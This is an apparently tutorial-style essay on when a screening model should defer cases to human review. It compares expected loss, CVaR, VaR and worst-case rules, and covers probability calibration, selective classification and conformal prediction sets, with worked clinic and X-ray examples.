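Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 patients in a year, each with a 1% probability of disease. Clearing them all costs 1,000 on average, and reviewing them all costs 2,000 for certain. If the clinic applies CVaR to each patient separately, it reviews everyone.

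If the clinic applies CVaR to the year's total cost, it can reach the opposite decision. When patients' outcomes are independent, the clinic misses an average of ten diseases a year, and an average of about 17 in the worst 5% of years. Those 17 misses cost about 1,700, which is less than reviewing everyone, so the clinic should clear all 1,000 patients. The average cost per patient in the worst 5% of outcomes falls from 20 for one patient to 3.45 for a hundred and 1.70 for a thousand, because good outcomes for some patients offset bad outcomes for others.

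Errors with a shared cause do not offset one another. Suppose a scanner has a 4% chance each year of developing a fault that nobody notices. In a year with the fault, 13% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 1% risk have the disease. In other years, 0.5% of them do. The overall average is still 1%, but in a year with the fault the disease is 13 times as common among these patients as the model predicts.

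| Policy for 1,000 patients | Average cost | 95% VaR | CVaR, worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all, independent errors | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 1,700 |
| Clear all, possible shared fault | 1,000 | 1,100 | about 10,600 |
| Review all | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The expected loss is the same with and without the fault. The VaR falls, because ordinary years have fewer missed diseases and the faulty years are too rare to affect the cut-off. Only CVaR rises, which is the strongest reason to use it. The clinic has to apply it to the year's total, because CVaR calculated for one patient at a time is 20 with or without the fault, as each patient's own risk is 1% either way.

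A supporter of expected loss can answer that 130 missed diseases in one year are worse than 130 separate misses, because they might destroy public trust in screening or overwhelm the hospital that treats the patients. If the clinic counts such a year as about three times as bad as the sum of its errors, reviewing everyone also has the lower expected loss. Expected loss can therefore account for shared faults if the losses are assigned to whole years and someone estimates how often the faults occur. The loss tables that clinics and banks use for individual cases include neither the losses for whole years nor the frequency of faults.

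VaR has a further defect when cases are combined. Clearing a patient with a 4% probability of disease has a 95% VaR of 0. Clearing two such patients, if their outcomes are independent, has a 7.8% chance of at least one missed disease, so the VaR for the pair is 100. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One is that the risk of a combination should never exceed the sum of the separate risks. VaR lacks this property, but CVaR has it, as Rockafellar and Uryasev show. Heath, one of Artzner's co-authors, described two practical consequences for finance in a talk of the same name. Using VaR can discourage firms from spreading their risks, and firms cannot use it to divide a risk limit among their activities. A screening programme that gave each clinic its own VaR limit would have the second problem.

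### The case for caution

#### Unknown probabilities

The oldest argument for worst-case rules is that the probabilities needed for an average may not be available. Abraham Wald, the statistician who built a general theory of decisions around the minimax rule, thought the rule generally reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) quote this remark in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* and give the rule a foundation in terms of preferences.

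Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment in 1961 about betting on two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that black has a chance below one half in urn B, and the same preference for red implies that red does too, but the two chances must add up to one.

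A set of probabilities can explain it. Suppose the person thinks urn B could hold between 40 and 60 black balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. Then a bet on either colour from urn B has at worst a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that this pattern of reasoning follows from a short list of requirements, most of them standard. They weaken independence so that it applies only when the prospect added to both sides has the same value whatever the truth turns out to be. They also add uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two prospects never considers a random mixture of them worse than either. Someone's preferences meet the requirements exactly when that person ranks actions by

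min over P in C of E_P[utility],

where C is some closed and convex set of distributions. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, as in the original, the theorem does not fix how large C should be. A person with a wide set and a person with a narrow one are equally consistent, so the theorem permits caution without telling the clinic how much to adopt.

One good reply to Ellsberg's example is that someone who dislikes urn B can toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the urn contains. A clinic without a reviewer could also randomise for patients whose risk lies between 0.5% and 5%. If it cleared one such patient in 21 at random and recalled the rest, the expected loss would be 4.76 at every possible p, slightly better than the worst case of 4.975 for recalling them all. Simeone notes that robust rules can favour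 random choices, but that these conflict with consistency because two identical patients could get different decisions. Few clinics would send patients home at random for so small a gain, and a clinic that can refer them to a reviewer for a loss of 2 has no reason to.

Kuhn and colleagues also cite evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities. Brain-imaging studies link this aversion to regions involved in emotion and control, and rhesus macaques show it too when they gamble for juice. This explains why worst-case rules feel natural, but it is weak evidence that they are right, since both people and monkeys can choose badly. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that expected utility theory's failure to predict what people do does not settle what they should do.

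A better argument for the worst-case criterion is that treating an estimate as the truth leads to promises that often fail. If the clinic estimates p from past patients and promises the average loss that the estimate implies, Simeone shows that, even with plenty of data, the true average loss is higher than promised about half the time. Choosing the best-looking option makes this worse, because the patients who seem safest include those whose risk the clinic has underestimated. Operations researchers call this the optimiser's curse. The clinic can limit the risk of a broken promise by instead promising the worst average loss over a set of distributions. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss exceeds the promise with probability at most δ.

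#### Harm that nobody can undo

A needless recall lasts a week or two, but the spread of a cancer cannot be reversed. The losses should reflect part of this difference, since the clinic can assign a smaller loss to missing a slow-growing disease that the next annual scan would still catch in time. Deferral also has some value simply because it keeps the choice open. Once the patient has gone home, the clinic may learn nothing more until symptoms appear.

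Irreversibility still weakens the long-run argument for the average-case criterion. Someone who takes a favourable gamble with a 1% chance of ruin a hundred times has only a 37% chance of surviving all of them. The average outcome across many such people may be excellent, even though most of them are ruined along the way. This matters for a small bank or a single patient. A national screening programme does not end when it misses a disease, so for the programme as a whole irreversibility is mainly a reason to set the penalty for a miss carefully.

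#### Duties to each patient

An average-case criterion allows benefits to some people to outweigh harm to others. In the screening example, the clinic accepts one missed disease to avoid 50 reviews, although the patient with the disease doesn't benefit from the time saved. A worst-case criterion seems to give more weight to the harm to that patient.

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about a similar question. Both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who in it they would be. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst position, while Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads to the highest average utility. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the two set-ups express different moral ideals, though commentators often mistake the disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's set-up expresses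 autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate persons, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for the total. If Moehler is right, the clinic cannot use a theorem about rational choice to decide which of these it owes its patients.

Still, a ceiling on the risk that any one patient has to bear fits a duty to each patient better than minimax does. Reviewers have limited time, and an hour spent on someone with a one-in-a-million risk is an hour taken from someone at 5%, to whom the clinic owes the same duty. The expected-loss rule already sets such a ceiling, because under it the clinic sends nobody home whose stated risk is above 2%. A clinic that finds this too high can lower it to 1%, but for patients just above 1%, it would then spend about 200 on reviews for each missed disease it prevents. Any such ceiling relies on accurate stated risks, which may be wrong for the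 worst-served groups.

### The objection that worst-case rules are wasteful or arbitrary

Kuhn and colleagues report a common complaint that rules based only on the worst outcome treat every possibility alike and can be too conservative to use. Applying CVaR to each patient has a milder form of the same problem. If 10,000 people each have a 0.5% probability of disease, reviewing them all costs 20,000 and prevents about 50 missed diseases. The clinic therefore prevents missed diseases at a cost of about 400 each, although it values the harm of each one at 100.

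The minimax choice can also depend on which possibilities are listed, however unlikely they are. Deferring every patient was best when the reviewer never erred. If the reviewer might miss the disease, the worst-case loss from deferring becomes 102, and recalling everyone is best, at 5. If the follow-up tests might also cause a fatal complication, with a loss of 200, the worst-case loss from recalling becomes 205. A deferred patient could have the same complication, so clearing everyone is now best, with a worst-case loss of 100. Yet a complication that occurs once in 100,000 tests adds only 0.002 to the expected loss of a recall.

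Leaving out an outcome with a tiny probability usually changes expected loss little, but it can reverse a minimax decision. Defenders of caution can fairly reply that expected loss also needs a list of outcomes, and that leaving one off amounts to giving it a probability of zero. This reply works better for criteria between the two extremes. Under CVaR with α = 5%, for example, the fatal complication adds at most 0.04 to the loss from a recall, because its weight still depends on its probability.

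Another approach, used in distributionally robust rules, is to let data determine the size of the set of distributions considered. Early versions fixed a few features of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these features, so the sets always included implausible ones. Kuhn and colleagues describe later versions, which include all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. That distance can shrink as data accumulate, until the worst-case rule becomes the ordinary average-case rule.

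How quickly this happens depends on the method used to build the set. Simeone gives a general formula for a distance r that contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

r = √[ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ],

where k is the number of possible states and n the number of similar past cases. Suppose 1% of 1,000 similar patients had the disease. With k = 2 and δ = 5%, r is 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 5.7% and the clinic defers. It would need about 22,000 similar patients before it could clear anyone. But the standard exact calculation for a yes-or-no outcome gives an upper limit of about 1.7% with the same 1,000 patients, at 95% confidence, and the clinic can clear them already. Much of the waste that people blame on worst-case reasoning may come from loose bounds of the first kind.

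Reviewing every patient is seldom the only way to protect against a rare failure. In the example of the faulty scanner, the clinic could review a random 50 of the patients it has cleared, at a cost of 100. In a year with the fault, reviewers would find disease in six or seven of them, compared with none in most other years.

### Which criterion suits which decision

Expected loss is the natural choice for a large programme if its errors are mostly independent, its probabilities are based on plenty of data, and its losses reflect how bad each outcome is. Rare, severe errors are not in themselves a reason to use another criterion, because expected loss accounts for both probability and severity. For example, a 1% chance of a loss of 100 adds 1 to the expected loss. A clinic that instead applies a worst-case rule to each patient will probably spend money on reviews when the same money would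 have prevented more harm elsewhere.

Giving up some average performance is much easier to justify when one cause can produce many errors, or when the organisation could not recover from a single bad year. A bank faces both risks if thieves discover a type of payment that its model always approves. It should therefore calculate CVaR for its total losses over the period in which it would have to absorb them, using an explicit estimate of how often such a discovery happens. If it can't estimate that frequency even roughly, a single CVaR figure will look more precise than it is, so the bank should calculate CVaR for a range of frequencies instead.

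A distributionally robust rule fits better when the probabilities themselves are in doubt, as with a new scanner or a type of patient the model has rarely seen. Under this rule, the clinic defers more at first and less as evidence accumulates, which does not happen under CVaR with a fixed α. The clinic has to explain where the limits of its range of probabilities come from, because those limits alone can determine the decision.

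Minimax is suitable only when nobody can defend even a range of probabilities, the list of outcomes is short and well understood, and the safe action has few drawbacks. If part of the harm would happen whichever action is chosen, minimax regret is preferable. VaR suits decisions in which only the frequency of failure matters, such as how many reviewers to employ so that deferred cases exceed their capacity on no more than one day in twenty. It is poorly suited to missed diseases because it does not measure how much harm lies beyond the cut-off, which is what the clinic most needs to know.

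## Getting probabilities that can be trusted

Under the expected-loss rule, the clinic clears a patient when the model's probability of disease is below 2%. Suppose the model gives a patient 1%, but 4% of patients like this one have the disease. The clinic then calculates an expected loss of 1 from clearing the patient. The true expected loss is 4, while the loss from a review would have been 2. Over 1,000 such patients, the clinic loses about 2,000 more than it would have by reviewing them.

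Overestimating a patient's risk does less harm than underestimating it. If the model gives 4% to a patient whose true risk is 1%, the clinic accepts a loss of 2 for a review instead of an expected loss of 1 for clearing the patient. An unnecessary review wastes at most 2, while wrongly clearing a patient can lead to a loss up to 98 greater than that of a review.

Many errors in the probabilities don't change the decision. The clinic defers a patient whether the risk is 10% or 20%, and clears one whether it is 0.1% or 0.4%. An error matters only when the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of a threshold, so small errors change decisions only near 2% or 60%. Each of these mistakes does little harm, since clearing a patient whose true risk is 2.5% has an expected loss only 0.5 higher than a review. But a large screening programme may have thousands of patients close to 2%, so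 the losses can add up.

### Where the probabilities come from

A neural network that chooses among several answers first computes a score z for each one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over all answers j.

The largest of these probabilities is a common measure of confidence, which Ruggieri and Pugnana call the softmax response. It requires no computation beyond the prediction itself, but it cannot show whether a risk like patient 8's 40% comes from many similar scans or from extrapolation.

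Other methods make several predictions for the same case and compare them. In principle, a Bayesian neural network does this best. It replaces each of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with a probability distribution, and averages the predictions over all plausible weights. This takes too much computation for modern networks (Maganti, 2026, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*), so engineers use substitutes that need less.

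| Method | Source of the different predictions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | several networks with different random starting weights | a full training run and a prediction for each network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network, with a random part switched off each time | one prediction per repetition |
| SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) | weights drawn from a bell curve fitted to those seen late in training | storage for the fitted curve, and one prediction per draw |
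| Test-time augmentation | flipped or rotated copies of the input | one prediction per copy |

The average of the predictions serves as the probability, and their disagreement shows how much the answer depends on which plausible model the clinic happens to have. One measure of disagreement is mutual information:

MI = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose two patients both have an average probability of 50%. For the first, every prediction is 50%, so MI is 1 − 1 = 0. For the second, half the predictions are 10% and half are 90%, so MI is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The uncertainty about the second patient is largely epistemic, and more data on similar patients might reduce it.

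Maganti compared an ensemble, dropout and augmentation as ways to estimate uncertainty when a model marks each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or background. A single prediction took 0.08 seconds per image, six flipped or rotated copies took 0.86, thirty dropout predictions took 2.65 and an ensemble of five networks took 3.90. Maganti also measured how often a wrongly marked pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly marked one. This was 88% for augmentation and 83% for the ensemble. For dropout it was 72% in the main comparison but 84% in a separate test of how many predictions to make. Because dropout's two results differ so much and there were only 20 test images, it is unclear whether the ensemble is better than dropout. Going from ten dropout predictions to thirty made almost no difference.

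### Correcting the probabilities

A clinic can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it, using held-out patients with known diagnoses. Suppose the clinic has 1,350 such patients, and the model gives only four different probabilities. The last three columns of the table show the corrections from three standard methods.

| Stated probability | Patients | With disease | Observed rate | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
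|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 14% |
| 20% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 14% |
| 70% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 64.9% | 48.4% | 56% |

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the formulas for a yes-or-no outcome:

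temperature scaling: new p = σ(z/T)

Platt scaling: new p = σ(az + b)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns log-odds back into a probability. The clinic chooses T, or a and b, to make the diagnoses it actually observed as probable as possible. Here the best T is 1.38. A stated probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, and dividing by 1.38 gives −3.33, which corresponds to 3.5%. For Platt scaling, the best values are a = 0.58 and b = −0.56.

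Isotonic regression starts from the observed rates instead of a formula, and requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. The observed rates break this requirement where they fall from 15% to 12%, so the method merges those two groups into one with 42 cases among 300 patients, or 14%. It keeps merging groups until the rates no longer fall as the stated probability rises.

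All three methods raise the largest group's predicted probability above 2%, so the clinic reviews those 1,000 patients instead of clearing them, and its expected loss for the group falls from 4,000 to 2,000. The decision for the 50 patients at 70% depends on the method. The clinic still recalls them after temperature scaling, but sends them to the reviewer after either of the others. The observed rate of 56% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is too large to show which decision is better. The difference is small in any case, since at 56% the expected loss is 2.2 for a recall and 2 for a review.

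Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, which is a problem for rare diseases because developers often make rare cases count more heavily in training. If each diseased patient counts ten times, the model's odds come out roughly ten times too high, and a patient with a true risk of 9% gets a probability of 50%. No value of T can correct that, but Platt scaling can, through b. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which customers will leave a company. Temperature scaling also could not repair the probabilities of the models trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, and isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five. Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it is also more likely to fit chance patterns in the held-out data.

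*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods for correcting a model's probabilities in nearly 2,000 experiments. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best on average were Platt scaling applied to the log-odds and two close relatives, and isotonic regression did worse than its smoother variants. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that an even more flexible formula, with a squared term, was better only when there was more held-out data. In *CalArena*'s tests, correction nearly always helped image classifiers, but for older kinds of model on tables of records, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone.

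### Measuring calibration, and what the bins can hide

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and observed rates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed rate in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|, summing over bins,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b. If each row of the table above is a bin, the gaps are 3, 5, 8 and 14 percentage points, and the ECE is 4.1 points. It falls to 2.1 after temperature scaling and 1.2 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression brings it down to 0.3, but that flatters the method, because these are the same patients that the clinic used to fit it. A fair comparison needs new ones.

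ECE can be zero even when the probabilities are badly wrong. With 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, the lowest bin runs from 0% to 6.7%. Suppose it contains 500 patients given a probability of 1% and 500 given 6%, and the true rate in both groups is 3.5%. The average stated probability is also 3.5%, so the bin shows no error. But the clinic clears the 500 patients given 1%, at an expected loss of 3.5 each, compared with 2 for a review. For this clinic, a useful check needs several narrow bins around 2%, with enough patients in each to estimate the true rate.

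Many papers instead bin cases by the model's confidence in its own answer, which can hide other errors. The model's confidence is 90% both when it clears a patient at 10% risk and when it recalls one at 90% risk. If it is right for 80% of the cleared patients and all of the recalled ones, and the two groups are the same size, its accuracy at that confidence is 90% and it looks perfectly calibrated.

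The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. For the ten patients of the running example, the model's score is 0.1625. Giving everyone the base rate of 30% scores 0.21, which is worse, although its ECE is zero. The score combines calibration error with refinement error, which measures how poorly the model separates the sick from the healthy. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated.

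Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing Brier scores for the same model before and after correction. Rescaling a model's output cannot improve how well it separates cases, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. By this test, methods that sort probabilities into bins often made predictions worse overall, even though they did well on ECE.

### How well current models are calibrated

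For years, the standard finding was that models were overconfident. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were right much less often than their confidence implied, and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. Newer models can be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several generations of models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a newer model, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 9.4 points because its confidence was too low. The Vision Transformer, an older model, had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer.

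The results were different on four collections of medical images, including breast ultrasounds and chest X-rays, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers. Correction also helped less on three of the four collections, and temperature scaling was more reliable there than isotonic regression, the reverse of the ImageNet result. So a clinic can't tell from a model's age or its results on photographs which way its probabilities will be wrong. Hekler and colleagues also found that a correction can do harm when the images change greatly after it is fitted.

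### Calibration and ranking are separate

Calibration doesn't determine whether a model is useful for deferral. The model that gives all ten patients a 30% chance of disease is calibrated but useless for this purpose. Tripling all the log-odds of the model in the running example makes it badly overconfident, but keeps the patients in the same order of confidence. The probability falls from 20% to 1.5% for patients 5, 6 and 7, and rises from 70% to 93% for patient 9. If the clinic reviews the two cases with the least confident predictions, it still picks patients 8 and 9, and the selective risk among the others is still 12.5%.

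If the clinic instead uses its cost thresholds of 2% and 60%, it now clears patients 1 to 7, and its expected cost rises from 18 to 104. Probabilities that only rank the cases correctly are enough to fill a review quota with the least confident cases, but not to decide whether a review is worth its cost.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied what limits the order. They compared real models with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If a model is right in a share a of all cases and accepts a share c, the ideal accuracy among accepted cases is

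1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger.

A model that is right 70% of the time could therefore accept 70% of cases without a mistake, or 80% of cases with an accuracy of 87.5%. Real models fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to noise in the outcomes, models too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and flaws in training or changes in the data. Noise can contribute the most. For one small language model, the gap averaged over all acceptance rates was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of a set of exam questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

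Recalibration does little to close the gap. Temperature scaling never changes how cases rank by confidence when there are two possible answers, and it rarely changes the ranking much when there are three or more. In one constructed example, a temperature of 3 changes the confidences of two cases from 57.6% and 51.2% to 41.1% and 42.8%, reversing their order. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on photographs in 100 categories, it reduced ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks closed more of the gap than any other method tested, because averaging several predictions can reorder the cases.

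Their work also suggests a check that developers can run, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors from the features the first one has computed. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On the 100-category photographs, the second model did better for ordinary and temperature-scaled networks, but hardly any better for ensembles. The analysis treats all errors as equally bad, so it does not directly show how to rank patients when one error has a loss of 100 and another a loss of 5.

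### Calibrating for the decision

Since only some errors in the probabilities affect decisions, it makes sense to test calibration through the decisions themselves. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a condition called decision calibration: the average loss that a decision-maker calculates from the predictions should equal the average loss that actually results. Let p̂(X) be the prediction for case X and δ the rule that turns it into an action. If Ŷ is an outcome drawn at random using the predicted probabilities, and Y is the real outcome, then

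E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))].

The clinic can calculate the left side before any diagnosis arrives. For the overconfident model at the start of this section, the left side is 1 per cleared patient and the right side is 4.

The equation must hold for every pairing of a loss function from a chosen set with a decision rule that is best for some loss function in that set. A small set gives a weak guarantee. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and "I don't know" has a fixed loss, the condition is the same as ordinary confidence calibration. That is enough for the simplest version of Chow's rule but not for the clinic, where the two kinds of error have different losses. If the set contains every possible loss function, the condition becomes full calibration, and the data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues choose a set between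 these two, containing all loss functions with a limited number of actions.

Zhao and colleagues' correction method searches for the division of cases among actions that makes the predictions most wrong on average, shifts the predictions in each part by the average error there, and repeats. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, using 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions. After about five rounds, the calculated losses were much closer to the real ones, but the real losses had fallen only slightly. A clinic that screens for one disease needs the method less, because it can compare stated and observed rates directly. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is hard to compute exactly, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation in practice. The guarantee applies to averages over many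 patients, so a clinic cannot promise any one patient that the stated risk is right.

A more ambitious goal is to estimate the expected loss for each case separately, and defer when it exceeds the cost of review. Vasilyev and colleagues compared ways to estimate this loss and found that rescaling the probabilities made the estimates worse. They suggest that rescaling improved accuracy over groups of cases at the expense of individual ones. They also tested how useful the estimates are for deferral. In one experiment, a simple model predicted a numerical quantity and each review cost 1. The average loss was 1.46 with the least accurate estimates of the model's errors and 0.85 with the most accurate. Three of the four estimators did worse than reviewing every case, which would have cost 1.00.

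Deferral can improve even when the loss estimates are less accurate on average. Deferring photographs based on an image classifier's own probabilities, at a review cost of 0.2, gave an average loss of 0.22, again worse than reviewing everything. Using probabilities from a stronger network reduced the loss to 0.13, although that network's estimates of the loss were further off on average (0.62 against 0.48). The average includes errors on all cases, but an error affects the decision to defer only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the review cost.

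### From an uncertainty map to a decision

Maganti's study of retinal photographs shows how much the deferral rule itself can matter. Each method of estimating uncertainty produces a map with a value u for every pixel, and Maganti tried three ways of using it. A global rule defers every pixel above one fixed value of u. An adaptive rule defers the most uncertain 25% of each image. A confidence-aware rule defers pixels with a high value of

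s = u · (1 − c), where c = 2 · |p − 0.5|.

If two pixels both have u = 0.05, one with p = 0.52 scores 0.048 and one with p = 0.92 scores 0.008, so the reviewer sees the first pixel sooner. Its score is higher because a small change in p could reverse the model's answer.

| Source of uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | global | 33.4% | 26.5% |
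| Dropout | adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | confidence-aware | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | global | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | adaptive | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Augmentation | confidence-aware | 12.1% | 55.1% |

With dropout, the confidence-aware rule reduced errors more than the global rule did, with a third of the deferrals. With augmentation, the two rules performed almost equally, so a good rule seems to help most when the uncertainty estimates are poor. The adaptive rule had the largest fall in errors, 79.5%, but it also deferred about twice as many pixels as the other two rules did with augmentation.

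The confidence-aware rule would be a poor choice for the screening clinic because it gives low priority to cases whose predicted risk is far from 50%. These include patients with a 5% risk of disease, for whom a review is most valuable when a missed disease carries a loss of 100. The rule makes sense only if both kinds of error are about equally bad.

Temperature scaling did not improve deferral in this study, and it slightly increased ECE, which was already low. Maganti concludes that calibration is the wrong target for deferral because it spreads errors evenly, while deferral needs them concentrated. The experiment supports the narrower point that rescaling does not help a rule based on ranking. But calibration does not conflict with deferral, because a calibrated model's errors are already concentrated where its confidence is low. It is wrong in 1% of the cases where its confidence is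 99%, and in 40% of those where it is 60%.

No human reviewers took part, and a doctor would rarely examine scattered pixels one by one. Maganti also identifies a more basic limit, which is that the model confidently marks some thin vessels as background. Because the uncertainty of these pixels is low, all three rules accept them, and rescaling the probabilities still leaves them among the last a reviewer would see.

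## Acting on a set of possible answers

Minimising expected loss requires a probability for every possible answer, and recalibration makes those probabilities right only on average. A model can instead output a prediction set, such as {pneumonia, COVID-19}, built to contain the true answer in a chosen share of cases, say 90%. Conformal prediction can build such sets from almost any model, even a badly calibrated one. The clinic then has to choose an action without knowing which answer is true, and decide how much to worry about answers outside the set.

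### Building the set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail. The method needs a trained model and a separate set of calibration cases with known answers. Suppose a clinic's model reads chest X-rays and gives probabilities for four diagnoses: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity (a hazy area in the lung). The clinic has 99 calibration X-rays and accepts a miss rate α of 10%.

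1. For each calibration X-ray, the clinic calculates a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It sorts the n scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th of 99. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For a new X-ray, the set contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.

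A patient with a 90% probability of normal lungs gets the set {normal}. One with 50% for pneumonia and 40% for COVID-19 gets a set with both. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds because, if the new patient is no different in kind from the calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis.

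This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets. It assumes that the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent patients from one population satisfy this, but a new scanner or an epidemic after calibration can make the assumption false.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration groups the clinic might have drawn. Across groups of 99 cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Making the groups four times as large would halve that. Small groups also limit how low α can usefully be. With 99 cases and an α below 1%, the method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α only by putting every diagnosis in every set.

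### The best action for a given set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) work out in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* which decision-makers should prefer prediction sets to probabilities. Calibrated probabilities suit people who maximise average utility, because acting as if the probabilities were correct does at least as well as any other rule that uses only those probabilities. Prediction sets with a miss rate of 5% suit people who minimise their 95% value at risk.

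For this second group, the best way to use a set is to apply max-min, the version of minimax for utilities, only to the answers in the set. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 50%, no other rule based only on the sets has a better value at risk under the worst distribution compatible with the sets' coverage.

Simeone gives a short argument linking sets to value at risk. If the true answer is in the set, an action's loss cannot exceed its worst loss over the set. The set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, so the loss is no greater than that worst loss with at least the same probability. Conversely, for any action with value at risk v, we can collect all the answers for which the action's loss is at most v. By the definition of value at risk, this set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. A clinic that cares only about value at risk can therefore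 do just as well by working with sets, provided that it designs them for its own losses.

Sets designed this way can differ from those in the three steps above. They contain the answers for which the planned action does well enough, and these may not be the most probable answers. They also allow more misses for some patients than for others, wherever this most improves the guaranteed result. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 2% chance of illness and the other half 15%. If every patient gets the set {normal}, it contains the true answer in 91.5% of cases. This satisfies a 90% guarantee, so the clinic can send everyone home, including the patients with a 15% chance of illness. A limit on average selective risk has the same weakness.

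The max-min rule as stated assumes that the action does not affect the answer. This is reasonable when the answer is a diagnosis, but not when it is whether a patient survives, because survival depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the rule to such cases by giving each action its own set of possible outcomes and choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

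### The answers left out of the set

The max-min rule ignores what happens when the true answer is outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the set but return to expected loss. They apply the distributionally robust rule to all the distributions that give the set a probability of at least 1 − α. Let in(a) be the worst loss from action a for answers inside the set and out(a) the worst for answers outside it. The largest expected loss is then

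in(a) + α · max(out(a) − in(a), 0).

If the worst answer outside the set is worse than any inside, the most harmful distribution gives it probability α, the most the guarantee allows, and gives the remaining 1 − α to the worst answer inside. Otherwise, all the probability goes to the worst answer inside and the second term disappears.

An X-ray example shows how the two rules differ. The table gives the losses from both papers, with one patient's probabilities. Wang and Dobriban obtained the first set of losses by subtracting Kiyani and colleagues' utilities from 10, then made a second set by multiplying the losses for the most serious mismatches by ten. Where a cell has two figures, the second is from the second set.

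| True condition | Probability | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 4% | 10 / 100 | 0 | 7 / 70 | 3 |
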